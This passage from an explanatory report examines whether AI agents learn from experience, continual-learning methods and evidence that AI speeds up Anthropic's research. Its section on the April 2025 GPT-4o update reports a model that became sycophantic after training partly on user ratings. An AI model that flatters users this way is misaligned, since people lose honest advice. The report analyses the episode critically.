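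There is less evidence from the products themselves. An initial test of CUGA found no significant benefit, but a software fault had stopped it from saving any new memories. After IBM fixed the fault, CUGA's success rate with GPT-4.1 rose by 1.4 points, which is within random variation. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it rose from 87.8% to 93.2% over two runs, but CUGA used 36% more tokens. The published evidence for watsonx Orchestrate is one example in which the assistant learned to convert an unsupported receipt file before submitting an expense claim.

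#### A verdict or the right answer

Tablan's memory tests varied the quality of feedback. The agents began with an empty memory and handled each of 97 simulated banking requests four times. In one condition, they found out only whether each attempt had succeeded, and in another they also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

Mistral Large's success rate averaged 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with verdicts alone and 17.0% with corrections. Corrections also raised Claude Sonnet 5's average from 24.8% to 39.7%. These results are strong evidence that better feedback produces more learning, though Tablan works for the company that makes the memory system.

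The gains came mainly from repeating the same requests. By the time an agent reached the later requests in the first round, its memory held lessons from most of the others, yet its success rate for that round was about the same as without memory. Tablan attributes this to the benchmark, in which each request depends on a different rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents improve on situations they have met before than that they learn the job in general.

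#### Memories of failed and repaired work

Agents can do worse with a record of a failed task than with no record. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, gave agents a complete record of an earlier task that had failed, the same record after feedback and repair, or no record, then asked them to do a related task. On 100 pairs of insurance and consulting tasks, agents succeeded 23% of the time with the failed record, 67% with the repaired one and 42% with none.

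Repairing the memory added 44 points, but 19 of those only undid the damage from the failed record, so the gain from learning was 25 points over a fresh start. Much of the useful knowledge was procedural, such as opening a ticket before acting and closing it afterwards.

The benefit did not appear on a second benchmark of banking, law and consulting work. Agents with the full repaired record succeeded on 41% or 45% of tasks, depending on whether they also inherited the earlier files, compared with 44% or 47% from a fresh start. In one case, the new request specified a method of discounting future cash flows. The agent calculated the result that way but submitted one from a different method, because its memory described that method, which had been right for the earlier client, as approved by the user.

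### Why the results differ from those on long single tasks

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved for hours on EdgeBench's long tasks, but in July the same two models gained nothing from 30 playthroughs of a board game. Because the models were the same, the difference must come from the tasks and from what the agents carried forward.

Part of the answer is that an agent can return to unfinished work within a single task, but in a new game only its notes remain. The quality of the feedback matters as well:

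| Test | Feedback | Tasks | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-bench, July | Game events, with agents left to identify the objectives | Same game | About 0 |
| EBR-bench, October | As above | Same game | 2 to 5 of 21 objectives |
| Learn2Play Bench | Result of every action and a final score | Same game, often with new details | 1 to 16 points |
| AgentStream | Agent's own judgement and visible outcomes | New tasks | About 1 point |
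| IBM on AppWorld | Reliable verdict on each practice task | New tasks in the same apps | 0 to 11 points |

In EdgeBench's gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 could tell what to improve from frequent scores for each part of the work. A poor result in Earthborne Rangers may come from the deck, an early tactical mistake or bad luck, and an agent has only a few games to work out which. Tablan's comparison most directly supports the explanation that learning depends on the feedback, because it changed the feedback while keeping the model and tasks the same.

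Familiarity probably matters too. Knowledge of programming helps a model understand why a test failed, but a model that already knows a field has less to learn from practice, which may be why GLM-5 gained nothing on AppWorld. Unfamiliarity alone does not prevent learning, since the Learn2Play games were entirely new. But those games were short and depended on a few hidden rules, while Earthborne Rangers requires a strategy that works over several hours of human play.

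The quality of the notes seems to explain much of the change between July and October. Epoch AI observes that more capable models take better notes and gain more from practice. ARC Prize likewise found that Astra's notes on unfamiliar games were notably more precise and dense than other models'. This evidence is only a correlation, because newer models also play better in other ways.

In a more direct test, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) used RL to train one model to write advice for another, whose weights stayed frozen (*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*). They scored each piece of advice by how well the second model did when it used the advice to repeat the same tasks. The trained adviser beat an untrained one on most kinds of task that it had not met in training. Better training can therefore help later models learn more from use, even if no released model changes its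 own weights. Both models had only about 7 billion weights and worked in simple text and grid worlds, so it is uncertain how much frontier models would gain from the same method.

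## Updating a model after release

Notes can carry a lesson from one task to the next, but the model's weights stay the same. The stronger version of statement C is that a released model's weights improve through use. Researchers call this continual learning, which means gaining lasting new skills from a stream of experience without losing earlier abilities.

The mathematics of training allows a company to update a model on yesterday's conversations. Companies hold back because of forgetting, unreliable feedback and the need to test every new set of weights, as outlined earlier.

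### How new training erases old skills

Catastrophic forgetting happens because the same weights serve many tasks, and training on a new task adjusts them without regard to the others.

A toy model with two weights shows the effect. It estimates café bills by adding a price for coffee and a price for cake. All its training bills were for one coffee and one cake and came to $10, so it learned a price of $5 for each. It then trains on new $3 bills for a coffee alone.

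| Training | Coffee weight | Cake weight | Estimate for coffee ($3) | Estimate for coffee and cake ($10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new bills | 5 | 5 | $5 | $10 |
| On new bills only | 3 | 5 | $3 | $8 |
| On new and old bills together | 3 | 7 | $3 | $10 |

Training on the new bills corrects one mistake but creates another. Weights of 3 and 7 would fit both kinds of bill, but the new bills contain no information about cake, so training on them alone never reaches those weights.

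Researchers measure forgetting by testing a model on each task just after it learns it, and again after it has trained on all the later tasks. The average change in score is called backward transfer, and a negative value means forgetting. On TRACE, a series of eight tasks, *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports −13.9 points for a model that simply trained on one task after another. A method that also penalised the model for moving away from its earlier outputs reduced the drop to 1.0 point.

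It is unclear whether larger models forget more. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models do. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites studies in which larger models and models with broad pretraining forget less. It adds that developers already train models in several very different stages, which could not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Lost skills can often be recovered. In some experiments, a network that could no longer do an old task still held the relevant information, and retraining its last layers restored the skill.

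These are good reasons to think forgetting is manageable when a developer plans the training. They are weaker reasons to expect the same when a model learns from its users, because conversations arrive in no planned order and nobody has balanced them with data for the model's other skills.

### Unreliable feedback and repeated testing

Even a model that forgot nothing could draw the wrong conclusions from new training data. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights. The model trained on companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, to predict whether each company's share price would rise over the following 30 days. With GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, its accuracy fell on both past and future years.

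Share prices depend on much that is not in an annual report, so correct predictions are often lucky, and GRPO rewards the lucky ones too. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer has a similar weakness, since the user may not know whether the answer is right. Some users would also give misleading feedback on purpose.

Updating a model also makes it harder to test, because test results apply only to the set of weights that was tested. A company could test each update, but thorough tests can take weeks, and by then a model that learns every day would have changed many times.

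### Methods that limit forgetting

The oldest remedy is replay, in which the developer mixes old training material with the new. Replay produced the last row of the café table, and it also works at much larger scale. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) updated language models with up to 10 billion weights on hundreds of billions of tokens of new text, mixing in some of the old text and adjusting the size of the training steps. The updated models matched models retrained from scratch on everything, using a fraction of the computing power. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, point out that replay requires the developer to keep the old data, which can be a problem if it contains private conversations.

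Another approach freezes the original weights and trains a small module, called an adapter, alongside them. The most common version is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In the café example, the model would keep both prices at $5 and add a correction of −$2 for customers who buy only coffee. The model keeps its original skill as long as the software applies the correction only to those customers. Applying it to every bill would make the old estimates wrong again.

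Sparse updates change only the weights most closely connected with the new material. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) built a model that has a large bank of memory slots and uses only a few of them for each token. To teach the model new facts, they updated only the slots it used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%. Learning the same facts lowered that score by 89% when they updated all the weights and by 71% when they trained a LoRA adapter. An adapter that stays switched on can therefore cause severe forgetting even though the original weights remain intact.

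Google's Nested Learning changes the model's design so that different parts learn at different speeds. The design, called Hope, adds layers between the constantly changing context and the frozen weights. Some of these layers update after every short stretch of text and others much less often, so the model can store new information in the fast layers without immediately changing the slow ones.

The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which researchers added part of this design to a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion weights. The model had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. An ordinary model lost most of its ability in the first language after learning the second. A version with three speeds of learning did almost as well as a model trained on only one language.

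Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was "not a breakthrough" and probably just made the model forget a little less. He noted that people still had to supply neatly prepared data. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that his results were enough to solve continual learning. The largest model that Google trained from scratch with the design had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have.

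No method of updating a model has worked best in every situation. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B. When the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, self-distillation did best and was the only method that left all three scores at or above their starting level. Self-distillation trains the model on new material while keeping it close to its previous version.

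Self-distillation did badly when facts changed. The researchers tested it on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and on others that had stayed the same. It learned the changes poorly, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO, which had failed on share prices, did better here because each answer was clearly right or wrong. A deployed assistant would need to handle both kinds of change.

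### Online Experiential Learning

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to a model that learns from its own use. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) turned a model's notes into changes to its weights. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights and two small text games with hidden rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3 × 3 grid while avoiding two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a 6 × 6 grid.

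Each round has three steps:

1. The model plays a set of games and writes general lessons from what happened. It receives descriptions of the results, such as hitting a wall, but no scores.
2. A frozen copy of the model gets these lessons in its context and acts as a teacher. The model itself works without the lessons, and training shifts its token probabilities towards the teacher's.
3. The updated model plays new games, which provide material for the next round.

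The first round gave these results on maps that the models had not trained on:

| Game and model | Wins before | Wins with lessons in context | Wins after training, without lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion weights | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Sokoban, 4 billion weights | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |

The trained models did better than models that read the lessons, so training had done more than copy the lessons into the weights. Further rounds raised the scores again. By the third round, the smallest model's answers on Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter.

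The lessons had to suit the model being trained. When the smallest model trained on lessons from a model more than twice its size, it won only 22.7% of its Frozen Lake games. Training on records of past games instead of lessons hardly helped, leaving the Sokoban score at 7.8%.

Dong and colleagues checked for forgetting with IF-Eval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions, such as using a required format. The smallest model's score stayed close to the original. The score of a comparison version, trained on the teacher's answers instead of its own, clearly declined. Training on a model's own answers probably causes less forgetting because it requires smaller changes to the model's existing behavior.

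The model did learn through changes to its weights, but the demonstration was narrow. A model that wins 31% of games on a nine-square grid is still a poor player. IF-Eval covers only one kind of ability, so the model could have become worse at maths, programming or general knowledge without the researchers noticing. The "users" were simulated games that always returned accurate results.

### Self-Direction

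In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) used a larger model and more realistic work. Their system, Self-Direction, gives an agent a new adapter for each mistake it makes. They based the agent on Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights, and tested the system on web research, office tools, command-line programming and websites.

The agent first attempts every task with its original weights. If a grader reports a failure, the model reviews its own record of the attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour. The software uses these examples to train an adapter, which adds at most about 0.02% to the number of weights, and the agent tries again. If the second attempt also fails, the agent makes one last attempt without the adapter. Writing the examples and training the adapter takes about eight minutes on one specialised chip. The software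 stores the adapter and can load it later for a task with a similar description.

On the 165 tasks of GAIA, which mostly require research on the web, the success rate rose from 38.8% to 55.8%. Because the agent gets extra attempts only at tasks it has failed, the fair comparison is again with plain retries:

| Method | GAIA tasks solved, out of 165 |
|---|---|
| First attempt only | 64 |
| Retry with written reflections in context | 75 |
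| Three plain attempts | 82 |
| Self-Direction | 92 |

Plain retries account for 18 of the 28 extra successes, which leaves Self-Direction a benefit of 10 tasks, or 6 percentage points. Seven of Self-Direction's 28 came from its last attempt, which used no adapter. Its advantage over retrying was smaller in other comparisons. In one on the command-line tasks, Self-Direction solved 66.3%, compared with 65.3% for three plain attempts. On 100 browser tasks, it solved 54, compared with 55 for plain attempts.

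A better test of learning is whether the repair lasts. Kansal and colleagues ran the agent three times on each of 185 tasks it had previously failed, allowing two attempts per run. With plain retries, it succeeded in all three runs on 18 tasks (9.7%). Stored adapters nearly doubled that to 35 (18.9%), but the agent still failed about four in five tasks in at least one run.

Some lessons also carried over to new tasks. The researchers trained 28 adapters on failures from GAIA's easiest level, then used them on 86 harder tasks. The success rate was 51.2%, compared with 40.7% for one attempt and 43% for two plain attempts. This is the most encouraging result in the study, although the gain over two plain attempts is only about seven tasks.

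#### How Self-Direction avoids forgetting

Self-Direction prevents forgetting mainly through its design. The original weights never change, and the agent always tries them first, so learning a new lesson cannot make it fail a task it could already do. The software can still load the wrong adapter on a retry. Kansal and colleagues combined adapters from three sets of tasks and checked whether the software would confuse them. It never chose an adapter from a different set when the similarity requirement was strict enough, but when the requirement was very loose, the wrong adapters sometimes lowered the score.

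Self-Direction also tested a single adapter trained on all the GAIA lessons. It recovered 15 to 17% of the failed tasks, compared with 28% for the full system with separate adapters. The lessons evidently interfered with one another, so Self-Direction mostly avoids the problem of combining them by keeping them apart. An experienced worker's skill consists largely of lessons that have merged into general judgement, and a growing collection of separate repairs may never produce that kind of judgement.

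The system also depends on feedback that it has failed, which the researchers got from benchmark graders. In ordinary use, a company would have to rely on complaints, automatic checks or the agent's own judgement, all of which miss mistakes.

### Products that retrain on user behaviour

A few companies already update specialised models very often. Cursor makes a program for writing software, and its Tab model suggests the next change to the code as the user types. The user either accepts or ignores each suggestion, which gives Cursor immediate feedback. The company handles hundreds of millions of requests for suggestions a day, and in 2025 it could release a new version of the model and collect enough data for the next in about two hours.

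Cursor uses reinforcement learning to teach the model when not to make a suggestion. In its example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and no suggestion scores 0. A suggestion with probability p of acceptance has an expected score of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected score by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

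In September 2025 Cursor reported that a new version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model had mostly learned to leave out suggestions that people did not want. That makes the product less annoying, but it is not clear evidence that the model got better at programming. The figures are also Cursor's own, and users can accept code that later proves faulty.

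Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, with updates as often as every five hours. At that rate a company would release more than 30 versions a week, so it could only run quick automatic tests on each. Such limited testing is easier to justify for a programming tool, whose users check and run the code, than for a general assistant that also gives medical or emotional advice.

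#### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI trained partly on users' ratings, shows what can go wrong when it is less clear whether an answer is good. OpenAI trained the new version in the usual way, and the model did not update itself during conversations. OpenAI also tested the update before releasing it, but the sycophancy still reached the public.

According to OpenAI, its standard tests showed no problem, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. Before withdrawing it, the company changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap.

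The trial with users could not catch the fault because, like the training signal, it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. An update can therefore score well on its training feedback and on a test of similar feedback while the model gets worse at giving honest advice.

This is strong evidence that optimising for user approval is risky, though the ratings were only one of several changes in the update. The company could reverse the damage quickly because it had kept the earlier weights. A model that learned continuously from millions of people would need frequent saved copies and a way to detect gradual decline.

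### The slower route through the next model

Most learning from users takes more steps. The company collects conversations and ratings, removes those it isn't allowed to use, and looks for recurring failures. Staff can then write better example answers, build new practice problems, or train a model to predict which answers people prefer. The company adds this material to the training data for a later version, which it tests before release.

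The longer path avoids much of the forgetting, because the developer can train on old and new material together. It also gives people time to reject bad feedback, although they can miss it, as happened with GPT-4o. But corrections take longer to reach users. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, which implies an average of about ten weeks between updates, and a correction that arrives just after data collection ends has to wait for the following version.

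The improvement therefore comes in steps that depend on the developer's decisions. It is hard to tell how much of each step comes from user feedback, because companies do not publish comparisons of the same model trained with and without it.

### Whether continual learning is necessary

Patel considers the lack of learning on the job one of the main obstacles to AI that can replace human workers. He argues that it wastes computing power and that the most valuable information, such as how a particular organisation works and which mistakes the model tends to make there, appears only in use. He also thinks that what models learn in a session is worth keeping, because they learn from far less data in a session than in training, where they are about a million times less efficient than people.

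Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, goes further, saying in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that "all learning is continual" and that the field is odd for needing a special name for continual learning. He argues that the world is far more complex than any model or simulator, so a model's approximations need constant updating. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way.

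Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" using the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few little-used parts of a network. His group developed the algorithm mainly for a related problem, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new. His claim about forgetting in large language models is therefore a prediction that Oak Lab still has to prove.

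#### The case for longer contexts

Others think that longer contexts and better notes will be enough. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in his newsletter that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free", according to Transformer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* accepts that a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but notes that models have still produced new mathematics.

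Patel and Mowshowitz could both be right. A model that never learns on the job might transform programming, where most of the information it needs is in the files, but still be a poor substitute for an employee whose value comes from years of experience at one company.

The amount of experience a model can hold in context depends partly on the context's size. Kansal and colleagues calculated that full records of their agent's 101 GAIA failures would take up about 2.7 million tokens, over ten times the 262,144-token context of its model, Qwen3.6-27B. The lessons from those failures, with their explanations, came to about 410,000 tokens, which is still too much for Qwen3.6-27B but would fit easily into the 1-million-token context of some frontier models. A longer context therefore lets a model accumulate much more experience before it runs out of room, especially if it keeps lessons instead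 of full records.

Lessons stored in a model's instructions can also be forgotten. In the comparison of eight methods, GEPA repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights. This raised the model's score on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared once GEPA had rewritten the instructions for biology. In experiments by Dong and colleagues and by Kansal and colleagues, lessons also worked better in the weights than in the context. However, all three studies used fairly small models, and frontier models make much better use of notes.

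Giving a model new information in its context is cheaper than updating its weights for each user. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that a company can serve many people cheaply because the same chips process their requests together, using one shared set of weights. If every user had a different set, the company would lose much of that saving. The essay predicts that weight updates will appear first where many people can share them, or where a large business will pay for a model trained on its documents and procedures.

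#### The prediction for 2026

Some people at Anthropic expected a solution soon. In August 2025 Amodei said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

By mid-November 2026, no frontier developer had publicly released a general-purpose model whose weights keep learning from its users. Kansal and colleagues wrote in October that an agent's recovery from a mistake is still lost when the session ends. The prediction therefore looks likely to fail if "solved" means lasting changes to the weights.

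Douglas did not define a "satisfying solution", and a looser reading of the phrase would include external memory. His case is stronger on that reading, because by October frontier models had begun to improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, but the gains were still too modest to count as a solution.

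## Evidence from inside AI companies

Published scores show that models are improving, but not how much AI helped to build them. To test statement D, that AI speeds up the development of its successors, researchers need to know how quickly a company's models improved and how quickly they would have improved without AI's help. The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

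### What METR could see

METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR staff had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and figures on code and AI use. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic excluded some particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and, in a few cases, withheld relevant data.

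The unreleased models included three that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

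Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This reason is plausible, but the redactions prevent anyone outside the company from checking the most important steps of the argument.

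METR's independence makes its judgement more credible. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial interest in appearing to make rapid progress. But METR initially considered a large acceleration unlikely, because research tends to get harder and progress depends heavily on compute. Most of the staff on the project came to believe in the acceleration anyway, though some disagreement remained.

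### How much faster Anthropic's models improved

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI, called AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. It concludes that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

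| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

The second and third rows come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment. They show that the confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if one method of analysis were correct. At the low end of the range in the second row, Anthropic's pace would have barely changed.

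Earlier estimates varied too. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it calculated that its index was rising 1.86 to 4.28 times as fast as before, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. That estimate relied heavily on a single model, which scored roughly 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Anthropic's later technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

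The later models make it less likely that Mythos Preview was an outlier, but the case still depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute may still have contributed to progress. If a company triples its training compute every year, the extra compute improves its models every year, but it cannot explain why they began to improve faster.

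### Why the public index looked steady

Over much of the same period, the best score on Epoch AI's public ECI rose by about 16 points a year after GPT-5, only slightly faster than the almost 15 points a year before it. Anthropic's own progress could have doubled without a similar change in the public index.

One reason is the delay between training a model and releasing it, but a constant delay would hide an acceleration only briefly. Suppose the score of a company's best internal model rises by 14 points a year until October 2025 and by 26.6 points a year after that. The table shows how much the best score would rise over the next 12 months.

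| Score | Gain in 12 months |
|---|---|
| Best internal model | 26.6 points |
| Best public model, always two months behind | 24.5 points |
| Best public model, with a delay that grows from one month to five | 16.7 points |

The public trend looks nearly steady only because the delay before release is growing. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and had not released it when METR's assessment ended, so delays of several months occur. But the newer unreleased models raised the estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9, so they probably explain a small part of the difference.

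The two measures also differ because METR tracked one company, while any company can set the record on the public index. If Anthropic started five points behind the record and caught up in a year when the record rose by 15 points, its own score would have risen by 20. Some catching up is plausible, since Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, was the first Anthropic model among the record-setting models listed earlier.

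METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, but METR offers two others. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case part of the acceleration is measurement error. Or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case including competitors' models would distort the comparison, and the figure for Anthropic alone would be more informative.

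The estimate also depends on the comparison period. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 25% higher than the measured one, the increase falls from 1.9 times to about 1.5 times.

The two indexes also use different sets of benchmarks. Anthropic's focuses on tasks that are easy to check. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. METR also says the index could err in the other direction, because its growth has sometimes understated the growth in models' practical effects.

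### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR thinks AI probably caused most of the current acceleration. Its rough guess is 80%, which it calls substantially uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

If Anthropic's old pace of progress is 1 and its new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. AI would account for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, and other causes for the remaining 0.18. Without the additional help from AI, the pace would be 1.18, so that help makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 / 1.18).

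This calculation treats the causes as amounts that add up. They could also multiply, with each cause speeding up work that the other has already accelerated. If AI then accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, the pace without it would be 1.14, which is nearly the same. The result depends much more on the size of the acceleration and on AI's share of it:

| New pace (old pace = 1) | AI's share of the extra | Pace without the added AI help | Speed-up from AI |
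|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.18 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 80% | 1.20 | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 55% | 1.45 | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 80% | 1.40 | 2.1 times |

In every row, AI contributes to faster progress, as statement D requires. The evidence for how much AI contributes is weaker than the evidence that progress has accelerated. Ruling out compute removes one alternative explanation, but better algorithms, a larger staff or a one-off gain from expanding RL could still account for more of the acceleration than METR supposes. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge how well METR separated these causes.

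#### Anthropic's own estimate

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This is consistent with METR's finding of a twofold acceleration, because METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, whatever the cause, rather than with its pace without AI. In the calculation above, a twofold acceleration implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times.

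The agreement is less exact than it looks, because Anthropic's staff already used AI between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI was already helping them, the total speed-up would be higher than the calculation suggests, and closer to twofold.

Anthropic was also less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August document gave a central estimate of acceleration just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. A reader of the public version could easily have thought the company was further from a factor of two than its own data suggested.

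The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold meant to warn early that AI is accelerating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its position under the policy.

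### What companies' own measures can show

Most of what the public knows about AI's role in building AI comes from simpler measures, such as how much code it writes. These measures show that people at AI companies use AI heavily, but they are poor estimates of how much it speeds up the development of the next model.

#### Lines of code

Benzinga reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its products and internal systems. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that a line of the new code is as useful as a line of the old. He notes that others at METR disagree with him.

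In a common economic model, if coding makes up a share s of a researcher's work, producing eight times as much code multiplies the researcher's total output by 8^s. That factor is 2 if coding is one third of the work and about 2.8 if it is half.

The result depends on the quality of the code. If AI takes twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, the amount of useful code has only quadrupled, and a share of one third gives a factor of 1.6. Even if researchers' output did double, the pace of progress might not, because many of their ideas need large experiments that compete for the same chips.

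#### The share of research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This share is a better measure than lines of code because it covers more of the research process, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

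The change alone is also weak evidence about speed. If people put the same effort into the remaining 74% as they once put into all the work, total output would be about 1.35 times as large (1 / 0.74). The true increase could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be lower if Claude mostly leads easy projects or ones that nobody would otherwise have considered worth doing.

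In an earlier internal study in August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mainly tedious ones. It isn't clear how that figure compares with the newer one, because delegating a task is different from leading a piece of research.

#### Staff polls

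Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had estimated about half that. Infobae reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

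Even if the employees were right about the tasks they had in mind, the company could still be moving less than twice as fast. In this invented example, AI makes part of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Limit if AI did that share instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
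| 80% | 3.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 7.7 times | 20 times |

The first row is close to the speed-up implied by METR's assessment. If AI affects 40% of the work, making it much faster at that part would hardly help. Further gains would have to come from extending AI to the other 60%, which might include waiting for experiments to finish, deciding what to try next and checking whether a result is real.

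METR has long doubted what people report about their own productivity. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed for only some tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, even though the developers believed it was making them faster (METR, 2025). Those tools are now old, and METR's later data suggested that AI had begun to speed developers up. But METR's method had become unreliable by then, so it could not say precisely by how much.

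Answers to a May 2026 survey depended heavily on how the question was worded. Respondents told METR (2026) that AI had made them a median of three times as fast, but had increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR expects speed gains to exceed value gains, and people also do more small tasks when a tool makes them quick. On one question, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025, around the time of the trial in which developers became slower. The two groups did different work, so the trial does not disprove the survey answers, but it is a reason not to take them literally.

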